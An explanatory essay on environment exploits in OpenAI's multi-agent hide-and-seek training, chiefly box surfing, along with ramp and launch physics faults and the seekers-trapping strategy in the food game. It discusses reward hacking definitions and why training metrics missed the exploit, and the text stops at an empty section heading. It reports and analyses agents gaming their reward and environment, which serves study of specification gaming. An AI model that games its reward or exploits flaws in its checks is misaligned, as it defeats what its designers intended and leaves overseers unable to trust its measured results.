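# Late-emerging environment exploits in long multi-agent reinforcement-learning runs

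## What are self-play and environment exploits?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called its reward. Many such programs train through self-play, which means practicing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. An environment exploit is a behavior that earns reward through a property of the simulated world that the designers never meant the program to use. The best-known case comes from a game of hide-and-seek that Bowen Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play, as reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages of strategy. In the fifth, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the walls that the hiders had built. The researchers had not foreseen this trick, now called box surfing.

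### One game of hide-and-seek

Each game of hide-and-seek starts with a reset, when the simulator generates a new layout of rooms and walls and places movable objects and two teams, the hiders and the seekers, in it. The seekers cannot move at first, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects before the search begins. A full game is called an episode. In hide-and-seek, an episode lasts 240 timesteps, and each timestep is one round of observing and acting.

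At each timestep, every agent receives an observation containing facts about the objects and other agents it can currently see, but not those behind it or on the far side of a wall. A neural network, called the policy, uses this observation and the agent's memory of the game so far to assign a probability to each available action, such as moving, turning, grabbing an object or locking an object in place. The agent draws its action from those probabilities, so it may act differently in the same situation, and new behavior has to start from this randomness.

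At each timestep, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, according to OpenAI's post on the project. Seekers get the opposite, and nobody scores during the preparation phase. If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the scored timesteps and the seekers spot one of them on the other 44, each hider finishes on +56 and each seeker on −56. The only other part of the score is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box or building a wall.

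Learning happens between batches of games. The policy starts out more or less random. For every action an agent took, the training algorithm estimates the advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went afterwards than a second estimator, the value function, had predicted. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If a hider accidentally pushes a box into a doorway and the seekers never get in, the algorithm makes that push slightly more likely. A single game is weak evidence because the hider did many other things in those 240 timesteps, most of them irrelevant, so the useful push stands out only when the algorithm averages over very many games.

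OpenAI made these adjustments with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes several learning steps from the same batch of experience, something that tends to wreck a policy if nothing restrains the steps. The restraint works through a ratio $r$, the probability that the new policy gives to an action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. For each action in the batch, with advantage $\hat{A}$, the algorithm tries to increase

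$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. The hide-and-seek runs used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the old policy grabbed a box with probability 0.10 and the grab turned out well, then raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective and raising it further gains nothing. For a grab that turned out badly, the gain from making it rarer stops at 0.08. This isn't a hard limit, since the ratio can still drift past the edge, but there is no longer anything to be won by pushing it there. On seven simulated robotics tasks Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no restraint at all, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1.

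The clip limits each update, but not how far the policy can move over a long run. If each update raised an action's probability by a fifth, 72 updates would take it from one in a million to about one in two. This is an illustrative calculation, not a measurement from a run, and it leaves out the main difficulty, which is that an action that rare must occur in a training game before an update can favor it.

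### Self-play and the autocurriculum

In self-play, an agent trains against past versions of itself. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual argument for this method, which is that the agent always has an opponent of suitable difficulty, neither too strong nor too weak to learn from. The opponent can also learn to take advantage of the agent's mistakes. TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that was the first to play backgammon competitively with human experts, learned this way. Agents can also train against different kinds of learners, as when a hider faces seekers that are learning too, so the task keeps changing in a way it doesn't for a robot learning to walk on the same floor.

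Leibo and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what an opponent adds. One person places black stones on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to run the stones along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for the sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another as each side adapts.

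How good a hider's action is depends on what the seekers do. When the seekers learn to get around a certain hiding place, a hider policy that used to win starts losing, even though it hasn't changed. Its habitual actions now have negative advantages, so the updates described above make them rarer, and the hiders drift toward situations they had seldom visited, without needing a bonus for curiosity. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They offer it as an answer to the problem that learning by reward can refine a useful behavior only after it has appeared, and complicated useful behavior almost never appears by accident. A changing opponent can divide the learning of such a behavior into several steps, each unlikely but possible to find by accident.

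A long self-play run doesn't automatically produce continued progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents adapting to each other cycle through the same few challenges indefinitely. Forgetting causes a similar problem, because if a policy forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can return and win again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually keep a varied set of older versions as opponents. Researchers still have to observe whether a particular game leads to progress or cycling.

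The underlying idea is older than its use in machine learning. By the 1970s, biologists were writing about evolutionary arms races, in which faster predators favor the survival of faster prey, and faster prey favor the survival of faster predators. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims staged such races in a physics simulator. His creatures had bodies made of jointed blocks and simple artificial nervous systems, both of which could change between generations. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. In a population of typically 300, the top fifth survived each round and produced mutated offspring. This method selects from a population instead of adjusting one network's weights, but the opponents change as they do in self-play. Some creatures learned to shove the rival away from the cube, others moved the cube or sat on it,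 and rival lineages evolved counters. In some runs the lead changed many times, while in others one species got ahead and stayed there.

Sims's creatures also cheated. His page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". Sims understood at the time that if a physics simulation leaks energy through a bug, or even through rounding errors, evolving creatures will sooner or later find the leak and exploit it.

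### Four ways to win a simulated game

"Cheating" is a loose word for environment exploits, covering behaviors that have little in common. A strategy can be surprising without being an exploit. For example, a hider may drag a box into a doorway and lock it there. Nobody programmed this strategy or rewarded it directly, but it is more or less intended, because the designers made boxes that move and lock.

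Box surfing is an unforeseen use of the rules as coded. The rules let a seeker grab a box, even one it is standing on, and propel itself while holding on. Each rule looks harmless and the program carries out both correctly, but together they let the seeker ride the box. Checking the code line by line would not reveal an error, because the exploit comes from the combination of rules.

A fault in the physics simulation is different because the program isn't working as intended. Simulators compute motion in small discrete steps and approximate collisions, so an object pressed hard enough against another at a bad angle may pass through it or shoot off with more energy than it should have. Sims's leaks were faults of this kind, and *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports similar ones in hide-and-seek. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on the field, lists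 simulator bugs as a separate type of failure and suggests checking for them by seeing whether a hand-scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior.

Agents can also exploit an environment by leaving the intended playing area. A hider that can run away across an endless floor has no need to hide. This can happen even when the simulated physics is perfect. People take it for granted that hide-and-seek has a limited playing area, but a simulator has no such limit unless a programmer adds one, which is why agents are penalized for straying.

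These cases can overlap. An agent that squeezes through a wall because of a collision error has used a physics fault to escape. I would still keep the distinction because the repairs are different. A better collision routine does not prevent box surfing, and a fence around the play area prevents neither collision errors nor box surfing.

### Why an exploit need not be a flaw in the reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designers wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior, give the example of a household robot whose reward goes up as visible clutter goes down. It could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues that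 makes the idea exact. Write $J_{\text{written}}(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ collects under the reward in the code, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what it would collect under the reward that the designers really had in mind. The written reward is hackable if one can switch from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{written}}(\pi') > J_{\text{written}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

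The robot that stuffs the cabinets fits this exactly. The surfing seeker fits less clearly, because the code rewards seekers for seeing hiders, which is also their purpose in hide-and-seek, and the surfing seeker does see them. Apart from the penalty for straying, the game is also zero-sum, meaning one team gains what the other loses, and surfing shifts points from hiders to seekers just as any good seeking strategy would.

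One can still call box surfing reward hacking if $J_{\text{true}}$ includes a goal that was left out of the score. OpenAI hoped that competition would teach agents skills relevant to humans, and riding a box by pushing on oneself does not work with real boxes. If $J_{\text{true}}$ includes realism, surfing lowers it. The field has no settled usage. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* counts the exploitation of environmental bugs as one of six kinds of reward hacking, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists simulator bugs separately. Dharna and colleagues put gaming the training signal and breaking the environment's intended constraints in separate groups, but describe their categories as "somewhat overlapping".

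The narrower usage seems more useful for hide-and-seek because it helps locate the flaw. Someone who audits the clutter robot's reward has a good chance of spotting the problem, but the same audit of hide-and-seek would find a sensible scoring rule, because the movement rules made surfing possible. A gap in the environment can still be patched by changing the reward, as the penalty for straying does. In self-play, an exploit that wins a zero-sum game also becomes something the other team must learn to beat, so it enters the autocurriculum just as a legitimate strategy would.

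Box surfing appeared after hundreds of millions of games, although the rules had allowed it since the first one. If exploits of this kind appeared in the first hours of training, they would be little more than a nuisance for people who build simulators. But if behavior can change in kind that late, it is unclear how much early behavior tells us about where training ends. Early play may still be informative, because each strategy in an autocurriculum is an answer to an earlier one, and a person who knows the current strategy can try to guess the answer to it. However, the guess is limited to the properties of the world that the person has thought of.

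## What happened in the hide-and-seek run, stage by stage?

For each hide-and-seek game, the simulator places one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps among randomly generated walls and rooms that no agent can move. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them good wall sections. The same policy has to work in a game with one hider and nine boxes and in a game with three hiders and three boxes. The physics engine MuJoCo computes how the agents and objects move and collide.

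### What the agents can do

In the physics engine, each agent is a sphere, though OpenAI's videos show it as a smiling figure. The movement action applies a force that pushes the agent across the floor or a torque that turns it. The grab action binds the agent to the closest object for as long as the action stays on, so the object moves with the agent. The lock action fixes an object in place. An agent can use all three actions in the same timestep, but it can grab or lock only objects in front of it and within a small radius.

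Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers can't move a ramp that a hider has locked. Without this rule, a fort would give hiders little protection, because a seeker could unlock a wall and pull it away.

An agent's field of view is a 135-degree cone. It also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body to measure distances. It receives information about which team each agent is on and how much preparation time remains.

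The preparation phase takes up the first 40 percent of each game, or 96 timesteps, which leaves 144 for the search. Agents are penalized for leaving an 18-meter square. The whole team loses points if even one hider is visible, so each hider benefits from helping to wall in the others. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that the hiders came to divide the work, often with each one bringing its own box to the building site.

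All the agents in the reported runs used the same network weights, so "the hiders learn" and "the seekers answer" are shorthand for changes in one policy that played both sides. The team label in the policy's observations indicated which side it was on. Each agent still acted on its own observations and its own memory of the game. When the researchers gave every agent separate weights, the runs also went through all six stages but needed more games.

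During training, the value function received the full state of the world, including whatever walls hid from the agents. A hider inside a fort may be unable to see a seeker approaching with a ramp, but the value function can use the ramp's position when it estimates whether the hider's last action helped. The value function isn't needed after training, when the agents play from their own limited view.

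### From chasing to locked ramps

The researchers dated each stage by the number of episodes since the start of training. Multiplying by 240 gives timesteps, which better measure how much experience the policy had.

| Stage | New behavior | Episodes since the start | Timesteps since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the beginning | – |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders wall themselves in with boxes and lock them | About 25 million | 6.0 billion |
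| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move ramps to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | 24.0 billion |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million | 26.4 billion |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride unlocked boxes to the fort | 380 million | 91.2 billion |
| 6. Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | No count in the paper's text | – |

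At first the agents scurried forward and backward "like confused toddlers", according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). They then learned crude chasing and running away, which require only the movement action. But it is hard for a hider to stay hidden while running, because the seekers only need a line of sight and do not have to catch anyone.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts. They pushed several boxes together or against an existing wall and locked them, or sometimes barricaded the doors of a room. They now used the 96-timestep preparation phase to build a shelter that stayed useful for the rest of the game, whereas a hider that only runs away loses its head start once the seekers begin moving.

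After another 75 million episodes, the seekers were getting into the forts from above, because the forts had no roofs. The boxes were too high to climb, so a seeker would push a ramp against the fort, go up it and jump over the wall. The reward had not changed, and the ramps had been available since the first game. They became much more useful to the seekers once the hiders were spending their games behind walls that seekers could cross only from above.

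The hiders needed only 10 million more episodes to respond. In the preparation phase, they now moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where the fort would go, and locked them there before building it. They had already been moving and locking boxes for about 85 million episodes, which presumably helps explain the speed. Captions in the Quanta article also describe another defense, in which the hiders bring the ramps into the fort with them. Both methods stop seekers from pushing a ramp up to the wall. A ramp inside the fort is also out of the seekers' reach, but they can still climb one locked at the edge of the play area.

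The researchers thought they had seen the last stage, because the seekers could not unlock the two ramps and could not get on top of anything without one. According to Quanta Magazine, the four strategies so far had not surprised the team, which had predicted some of them, such as the forts.

Box surfing appeared after another 270 million episodes, or 64.8 billion timesteps, which made up 71 percent of the training up to that point. Baker told Inverse, a technology news site, that all of the nearly 500 million episodes took no more than five days. At a steady pace of 100 million episodes a day, the hiders would have been building forts after six hours and locking ramps away early on the second day, and box surfing would have appeared toward the end of the fourth. Someone who stopped the run at 300 million episodes, well over twice as many as it took to reach ramp defense, would have had good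 reason to report that hide-and-seek in this environment has four stages.

### How a seeker surfs a box

A game in the fifth stage begins like any game since ramp defense appeared. While the seekers stand still, the hiders move the two ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them. They then build a closed fort from boxes and lock those too, leaving any spare boxes unlocked. When the seekers are released at timestep 97, they can't move the ramps.

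A seeker drags a spare box to the edge of the play area and leaves it beside a locked ramp. The seeker climbs the ramp, which it can still do while the ramp is locked, and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and uses the ordinary movement action to head toward the fort, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. At the fort, the seeker is already at the height of the wall and can drop in among the hiders. It may not need to, because it can also see over walls from that height, and the score depends only on line of sight.

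The seekers lose points during the trip. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes the first 60 timesteps of the search, so they lose 60 points. If they then keep a hider in view for the other 84 timesteps, they finish with +24, whereas if they had not surfed into the fort, they would have finished with −144.

The seeker can ride the box because the movement action applies force to the seeker even when it isn't touching the ground, and the grab holds the seeker and box together. The force therefore moves both of them, whereas without the grab it would push the seeker off the edge of the box.

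Elementary mechanics makes the difference from a real box exact. Let $m_s$ be the mass of the seeker and $m_b$ the mass of the box, let $F$ be the horizontal force that arrives from outside the pair, and let $f$ be the friction between the box and the floor. If the seeker and the box move as one body, and $F$ is large enough to overcome the friction, they accelerate at

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m_s + m_b}.$$

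A person standing on a real box cannot supply $F$, because when they push the box forward, it pushes them backward just as hard, and the two forces cancel within the pair. Someone walking on the ground does get an outside force, because the ground pushes against their feet. The simulator leaves out the feet and applies the force directly. This is a reasonable shortcut for an agent on the floor, and the result looks like walking. But when the agent is on top of a box, the same code applies an outside force that has no source, and the box moves.

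OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that the agents had found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub, a trade news site, misreported these as strategies that the environment did not support. Any of the designers could have confirmed that the environment supported box surfing by putting an agent on a box and pressing the right keys, but apparently nobody had thought to try. Baker told Inverse that of everything the agents did, the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge".

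Ramp defense also created the conditions for box riding. As long as the seekers could push a ramp to the fort, they had little to gain from carrying a box to the ramp and riding it back. Once the ramps were stuck at the edge of the play area, riding a box let the seekers use a ramp that was far from the fort. They needed a ramp they could climb and a box they could move, and the hiders' routine left both available.

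### Locking everything

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes in place before building their shelter, so the seekers had no loose box to carry to a ramp and ride. In the 96 timesteps of the preparation phase, which once only had to be long enough for a run to the nearest corner, the hiders now had to deal with two ramps and as many as nine boxes, possibly scattered over the whole area, and still build the fort. A seeker needs only one box to surf on, so a team that locks eight out of nine may still lose.

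In this stage, teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The number of locked boxes grew more slowly than team size, perhaps partly because some games have only a few boxes, so a third hider soon has none left to lock.

After the hiders discovered surf defense, their average reward kept falling. The defense works if the hiders have time to finish it, but teams of one or two often ran out of time, which the researchers gave as the likely reason for the falling reward. The decline is inconsistent with *Ready or Not*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, which described locking everything as the "final, unbeatable strategy".

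The hiders' average reward can fall while some teams learn a new skill, because the average combines teams of different sizes. Suppose, using invented figures, that equal numbers of games have one, two and three hiders. Over some stretch of training, the seekers get better at surfing, and the reward of the smaller teams falls by 10 points a game. Over the same stretch, the teams of three learn to counter surfing by locking everything in time, and their reward rises by 10. The average then changes by $(-10 - 10 + 10)/3$, or about −3.3 points.

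### What the training logs showed

More generally, reward is a poor guide to the stages because one team gains what the other loses, so the curve shows only which side is ahead. It stays flat if hiders and seekers improve at the same rate, and also if neither side is learning anything. OpenAI made this point in its post and considered rating systems such as Elo, which chess federations use to estimate a player's strength from results. A rating can show that today's policy beats last week's, but not whether the policy has found a new strategy or become more accurate at an old one.

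The researchers therefore also measured the largest movement of any box and of any ramp in each game, and counted how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end. They took the same measurements at the end of the preparation phase, which helps separate the hiders' work from what happened once the seekers could move.

Several stages are easy to find in these records. When the hiders began to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. When the seekers began to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. When surf defense emerged, the hiders locked more boxes by the end of preparation.

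Box surfing left a much weaker trace. Box movement in the main part of the game rose only slightly. One reason may be that the measure records only the box that moved the most in each game. The hiders had been moving boxes for more than 350 million episodes, and a surfed box raises the figure only if it travels farther than every other box. The measure also ignores direction and purpose, a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged. A box that a hider drags ten meters to a fort counts the same as one that a seeker rides for ten meters. An engineer who had only these curves might well have attributed the small rise to chance, or to seekers bumping into boxes more often.

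People identified the fifth stage by watching the games and seeing seekers glide around on boxes. The statistics then helped show when the behavior had spread. This approach works for a game with at most six agents and eleven movable objects, which anyone can follow on a screen. The researchers expected it to become unworkable as simulated worlds grow, and they expected that designing a suitable measure for every possible behavior would also take a lot of effort. They proposed testing agents on separate tasks instead.

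The choice of what to measure also depends on what people expect. Someone who expects forts will count locked boxes, and someone who expects ramps to matter will track how far they move. Logging the number of timesteps a seeker spends on top of a moving box would probably have made the fifth stage, box surfing, stand out as clearly as the second. But anyone who took ramp defense for the last stage had not thought of box surfing, so they had no reason to log this.

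### How exact the dates are

The episode count for each stage is approximate because it stands for a period in which a behavior went from rare to common. The main curves also blur sudden changes, because they average three training runs with different random seeds (dotted lines show the separate runs). If surfing took over abruptly at 350 million episodes in one run, 380 million in another and 410 million in the third, the average would show a change spread over 60 million episodes.

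Press reports give other figures. Quanta Magazine put box surfing at "almost 390 million" games, close enough to 380 million to be the same observation rounded differently. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter put it at around game 450 million, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. The newsletter may have confused surfing with surf defense, which Quanta put at 458 million. Quanta's figure for surf defense is at least compatible with the published curves, which run to 500 million episodes. It would mean that the hiders took about 78 million episodes to counter surfing, compared with 10 million to counter ramps. The paper's text states only that the hiders responded.

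There is a larger discrepancy within the paper itself, which puts ramp defense at about 110 million episodes in its account of the stages but at 132.3 million in its separate test of how the scale of training affects progress. Each stage emerges gradually, so its date depends on how common the behavior must be to count as learned, and different runs also progress at somewhat different speeds. Using the later figure shortens the gap between ramp defense and box surfing from 270 million episodes to about 248 million, which is still 65 percent of the training up to box surfing.

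## Which behaviors were exploits, and did they all come late?

OpenAI described four unintended behaviors in its post on hide-and-seek. Seekers surfed on boxes and launched themselves into the air from a ramp, while hiders ran away endlessly with a box and forced ramps out of the play area. Box surfing is the only one with a published estimate of when in training it appeared.

### The four behaviors and who reported them

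*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, written by the people who built the environment, explains why box surfing works and when it appeared. Only one sentence, near the end, mentions the other exploits, which were hiders leaving the environment behind boxes and agents using inaccuracies in the simulated physics. The paper gives no episode counts for these.

Dharna and colleagues write that the runaway hiders appeared in the first versions of the environment, where the floor had no edge. These hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The "wall" was probably an elongated box, since agents cannot move the real walls. Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's post, reports that hiders did this only "in rare cases", when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Both accounts can be true if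 hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had it.

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, contains 26 anecdotes, including 16 that scientists recounted firsthand for it. The hide-and-seek story is not one of the 16. Its listed sources are OpenAI's post and Jeff Clune, a co-author of the collection. Clune did not work on the hide-and-seek paper, although its authors thanked him for his comments. The account of the endless floor and the hiders' constant victories therefore comes from someone informed but outside the team.

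The ramp trick is better attested, because Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's post on it. Hiders exploited MuJoCo's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Dharna and colleagues add that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. Neither account gives the exact cause, but such errors commonly happen because physics engines generally let objects overlap a little and then push them apart. If an agent has driven a ramp deep enough into a thin wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side.

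The seekers' launch is the hardest to classify. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned that they could shoot upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The Sociable, a technology news site, also relayed this from OpenAI. Leaving the ground at the top of a ramp is not in itself a physics error, since skateboarders do it too. What matters is the height. Suppose a seeker of mass $m$ reaches the foot of a stationary ramp at speed $v$ and keeps pushing forward with force $F$ over a horizontal distance $d$. With gravity $g$ and no losses to friction, it can rise at most

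$$h_{\max} = \frac{v^2}{2g} + \frac{Fd}{mg}.$$

A seeker that arrives at 3 meters per second and stops pushing can rise about 46 centimeters. If it rises higher, the simulator has added energy, as in the faults that Karl Sims's creatures exploited. OpenAI's description doesn't give speeds or heights, but a physics fault is still the likelier explanation because the researchers confirm that agents used such faults.

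| Behavior | Type | Main source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes | Unforeseen use of the rules as coded | *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* | 380 million episodes |
| Hiders run away endlessly with a box | Leaving the intended playing area | Dharna and colleagues | Early versions of the environment, no episode count |
| Hiders force ramps through the outer wall | Physics fault | OpenAI's post, quoted by Dharna and colleagues | None |
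| Seekers launch themselves from a ramp | Probably a physics fault | OpenAI's post, relayed by Packt Hub | None |

If the physics engine made no errors, the ramps would stay inside the walls and no launch could exceed the limit above, but hiders could still run away and seekers could still surf.

Dharna and colleagues classify box surfing differently, as a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI attributes surfing to the way agents move, but Dharna and colleagues add "[in MuJoCo]" when they quote that explanation, which shifts the cause from OpenAI's movement rule to the physics engine.

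### Did the run end in physics exploits?

The popular summary of the project is that the agents ended up breaking the physics of their world. OpenAI encouraged this reading in a tweet on September 17, 2019, reproduced in The Sociable, saying that the agents had developed six strategies, "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". *Ready or Not* likewise opens with agents "eventually hacking the game world's physics".

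However, the last of the six stages is a defense that uses the lock action in the ordinary way, and the stage before it, box surfing, comes from the movement rule. The ramp removal and probably the launches involve physics errors, but neither is among the six stages.

The tweet is fair if "break our simulated physics" means doing something that real physics forbids, as surfing seekers do. But a reader who takes the phrase literally may conclude that a more accurate simulator would have prevented box surfing.

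Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) places the ramp trick within the sequence of stages: seekers use ramps, hiders respond by exploiting the game's physics to throw the ramps out of the playing field, and seekers then skate around on blocks. Hackaday seems to have confused ramp removal with ramp defense, the fourth stage. In the runs that reached box surfing, ramp removal must have been rare or unreliable, if it happened at all, because seekers without either ramp would have had nothing to climb and could not have learned to box surf.

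### Which exploits came late?

The runaway hiders appeared early in the project, but not necessarily early in a training run. A team can work with the first version of an environment for weeks, and an exploit in that version might appear after ten million episodes or after 200 million.

The skills involved suggest a rough order. To run away with a box, a hider has to run, which agents learned in the first stage, and hold on to a box, which they were doing by the second. Some of OpenAI's tests also support an early date for this exploit. In two variants with less randomness, no walls and one agent on each side, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, and training produced only two stages. This takes the same skills as running away endlessly with a box, so those agents had them without going through six stages. Carrying a shield around inside the play area isn't itself an exploit,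 since the designers made boxes that agents can move and cannot see through.

The ramp exploits probably came later. Hiders gain little from removing a ramp until seekers start using ramps to enter forts. A hider could push a ramp through a wall by accident before then, but it would gain little from doing so, and training would be unlikely to make the action more common. Seekers likewise have little use for a launch until there are walls worth crossing. These are arguments from incentives, and an earlier version of the environment may have gone through its stages at a different pace.

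Which exploits appear in a published run also depends on which ones the developers fixed beforehand. Suppose a team watches the first 100 million episodes in each version of its environment and fixes every exploit it sees. Any exploit left in the final run will have taken more than 100 million episodes to appear, even if most exploits are quick to find. OpenAI fixed the endless floor before the reported runs. Box surfing may therefore be the exploit with a reported date partly because it appeared too late for anyone to remove it beforehand. One late exploit in a finished environment is weak evidence that exploits in general come late.

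Collections of anecdotes do little to settle the matter. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Clune and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, also covers other kinds of AI. In one story from the earlier collection, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. As with box surfing, the designers had neither imagined the movement nor ruled it out. But the robot had no opponent, so no other learner was rewarded for countering its trick.

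Both collections give good evidence that exploits are common across very different training methods. They cannot show how common, because the editors asked for surprising stories and nobody counted the uneventful projects. Dharna and colleagues also retell the robot story without giving the number of generations that evolution needed. Hide-and-seek is useful here because its researchers recorded when one exploit appeared and which strategies came before it.

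### The food-protection game

OpenAI also used its boxes and agents in several games about food. In one, hiders earned extra points by staying near food while out of sight, and they learned to build forts around it. In another, each piece of food disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new piece appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders needed a fort around the whole square. When each side of the square was one-sixth as long as the play area, they learned to build one after about 15 billion training samples. With a side of one-fifth, they needed about 45 billion. With a side of one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

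The food-protection game removed hiding from the score. The simulator scattered 50 food pellets over a large central square, two-thirds the size of the play area. Whenever one of the two seekers collected a pellet, both gained 3 points and each of the three hiders lost 3. The hiders could protect the food with seven elongated boxes.

A game lasted 200 timesteps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, both teams during the next 40, and only the seekers during the last 60, so the hiders' construction had to hold for those last 60 without their help. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers took a point from them when they got too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase.

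The researchers expected a large fort enclosing as much food as possible, but this never appeared. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders were walling in the seekers instead. During preparation, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance and quickly fetched a box once they had finished, without blocking their way out. The hiders also learned to secure the trap with two boxes. The researchers called this "completely surprising".

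In hindsight, the trap was much easier to build than the fort. A corner already has two walls, so a couple of boxes can close it off. In the earlier game, the hiders had eight boxes and still gave up on enclosing a square with sides a quarter as long as the play area's. If "two-thirds" also refers to the length of a side, the new square's sides were about 2.7 times as long, and the hiders had one fewer box. They could have protected part of the food instead, but trapping both seekers protected all of it.

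Like box surfing, the trap is an unforeseen use of the rules as coded. The researchers froze the seekers to give the hiders time to prepare, but other agents can still push a frozen seeker. The trap is physically realistic, and OpenAI presented it as a sign of complex behavior, not as an exploit. Seekers also start frozen in ordinary hide-and-seek, but none of that game's six stages includes such a trap.

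The researchers then varied the penalty for approaching the outer wall. Without it, the hiders needed about 35 billion samples to learn to trap the seekers, half as many as in the original version, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders needed about 140 billion samples, twice as many as in the original. They stayed near the center and used an elongated box to push the seekers toward the corner from a distance.

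A likely reason for the delay is that the penalty makes early, clumsy attempts lose points. At one point per timestep, a hider that spends 30 timesteps beside the wall loses as much as it would by losing ten pellets. A hider that pushes a seeker toward the corner but fails to trap it takes this penalty and gains little, so training discourages the attempts that could lead to a complete trap. The researchers give only one figure for each version, so the factor of two may partly reflect chance. Even the strictest penalty did not eliminate the strategy.

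It is unclear whether this counts as another late discovery. If a sample is one timestep, 70 billion samples are 350 million games, close to the figure for box surfing. If each of the five agents contributes a sample at every timestep, the number falls to 70 million games. The researchers also don't report any earlier stages for this game, so there is no sign that the trap followed a long period of seemingly settled play.

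### What the designers changed

OpenAI stopped the endless running by limiting the play area. Dharna and colleagues report that the team added walls and, "presumably" as a backup, a penalty for going outside. The 10-point penalty works only if it applies repeatedly, because a hider that stays out of sight for the whole search earns 144 points and would still have 134 after a single penalty. If the penalty applies at every timestep, as the other rewards do, the hider loses 10 points each time and gains at most 1.

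This penalty depends only on where the agents are, so it doesn't deter a hider from staying inside and pushing a ramp out. In a simpler version of hide-and-seek, with one fixed room and one ramp, the researchers also penalized agents for taking objects outside. Hiders in that version had an extra reason to get rid of the ramp, because agents could not lock it, but they learned to pull it into their room instead. The researchers don't say whether they added the object penalty because of the ramp trick, but it would remove the incentive for the trick. It would not fix the collision error itself, which agents might still exploit while keeping every object inside.

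The researchers could close a loophole in advance only if they foresaw it. In the first food game, they saw that hiders might chase the food and ignore the seekers, so they gave points for food only when all the hiders were out of sight. The hiders then learned to build forts around the food, as the researchers had hoped.

OpenAI left box surfing possible in the reported runs, so the hiders had to counter it by locking the boxes. Applying an equal and opposite push to whatever an agent is standing on would fix this directly by keeping the box in place. But a seeker on the floor might still be able to drag a box to the fort with a teammate standing on it. The teammate would arrive as high as if it had surfed, without breaking any law of physics.

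## Why did box surfing take 380 million episodes, and was it bound to appear?

A behavior can appear late in training because it brings no gain for much of the run, or because agents stumble on it too rarely for the updates to reinforce it, however large the gain. Both seem to have delayed box surfing. Surfing became worthwhile when ramp defense emerged, at about 110 or 132 million episodes, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. These dates suggest that a missing incentive can explain roughly the first third of the wait, and that rarity has to explain most of the other 248 to 270 million episodes.

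### When surfing became worth the trouble

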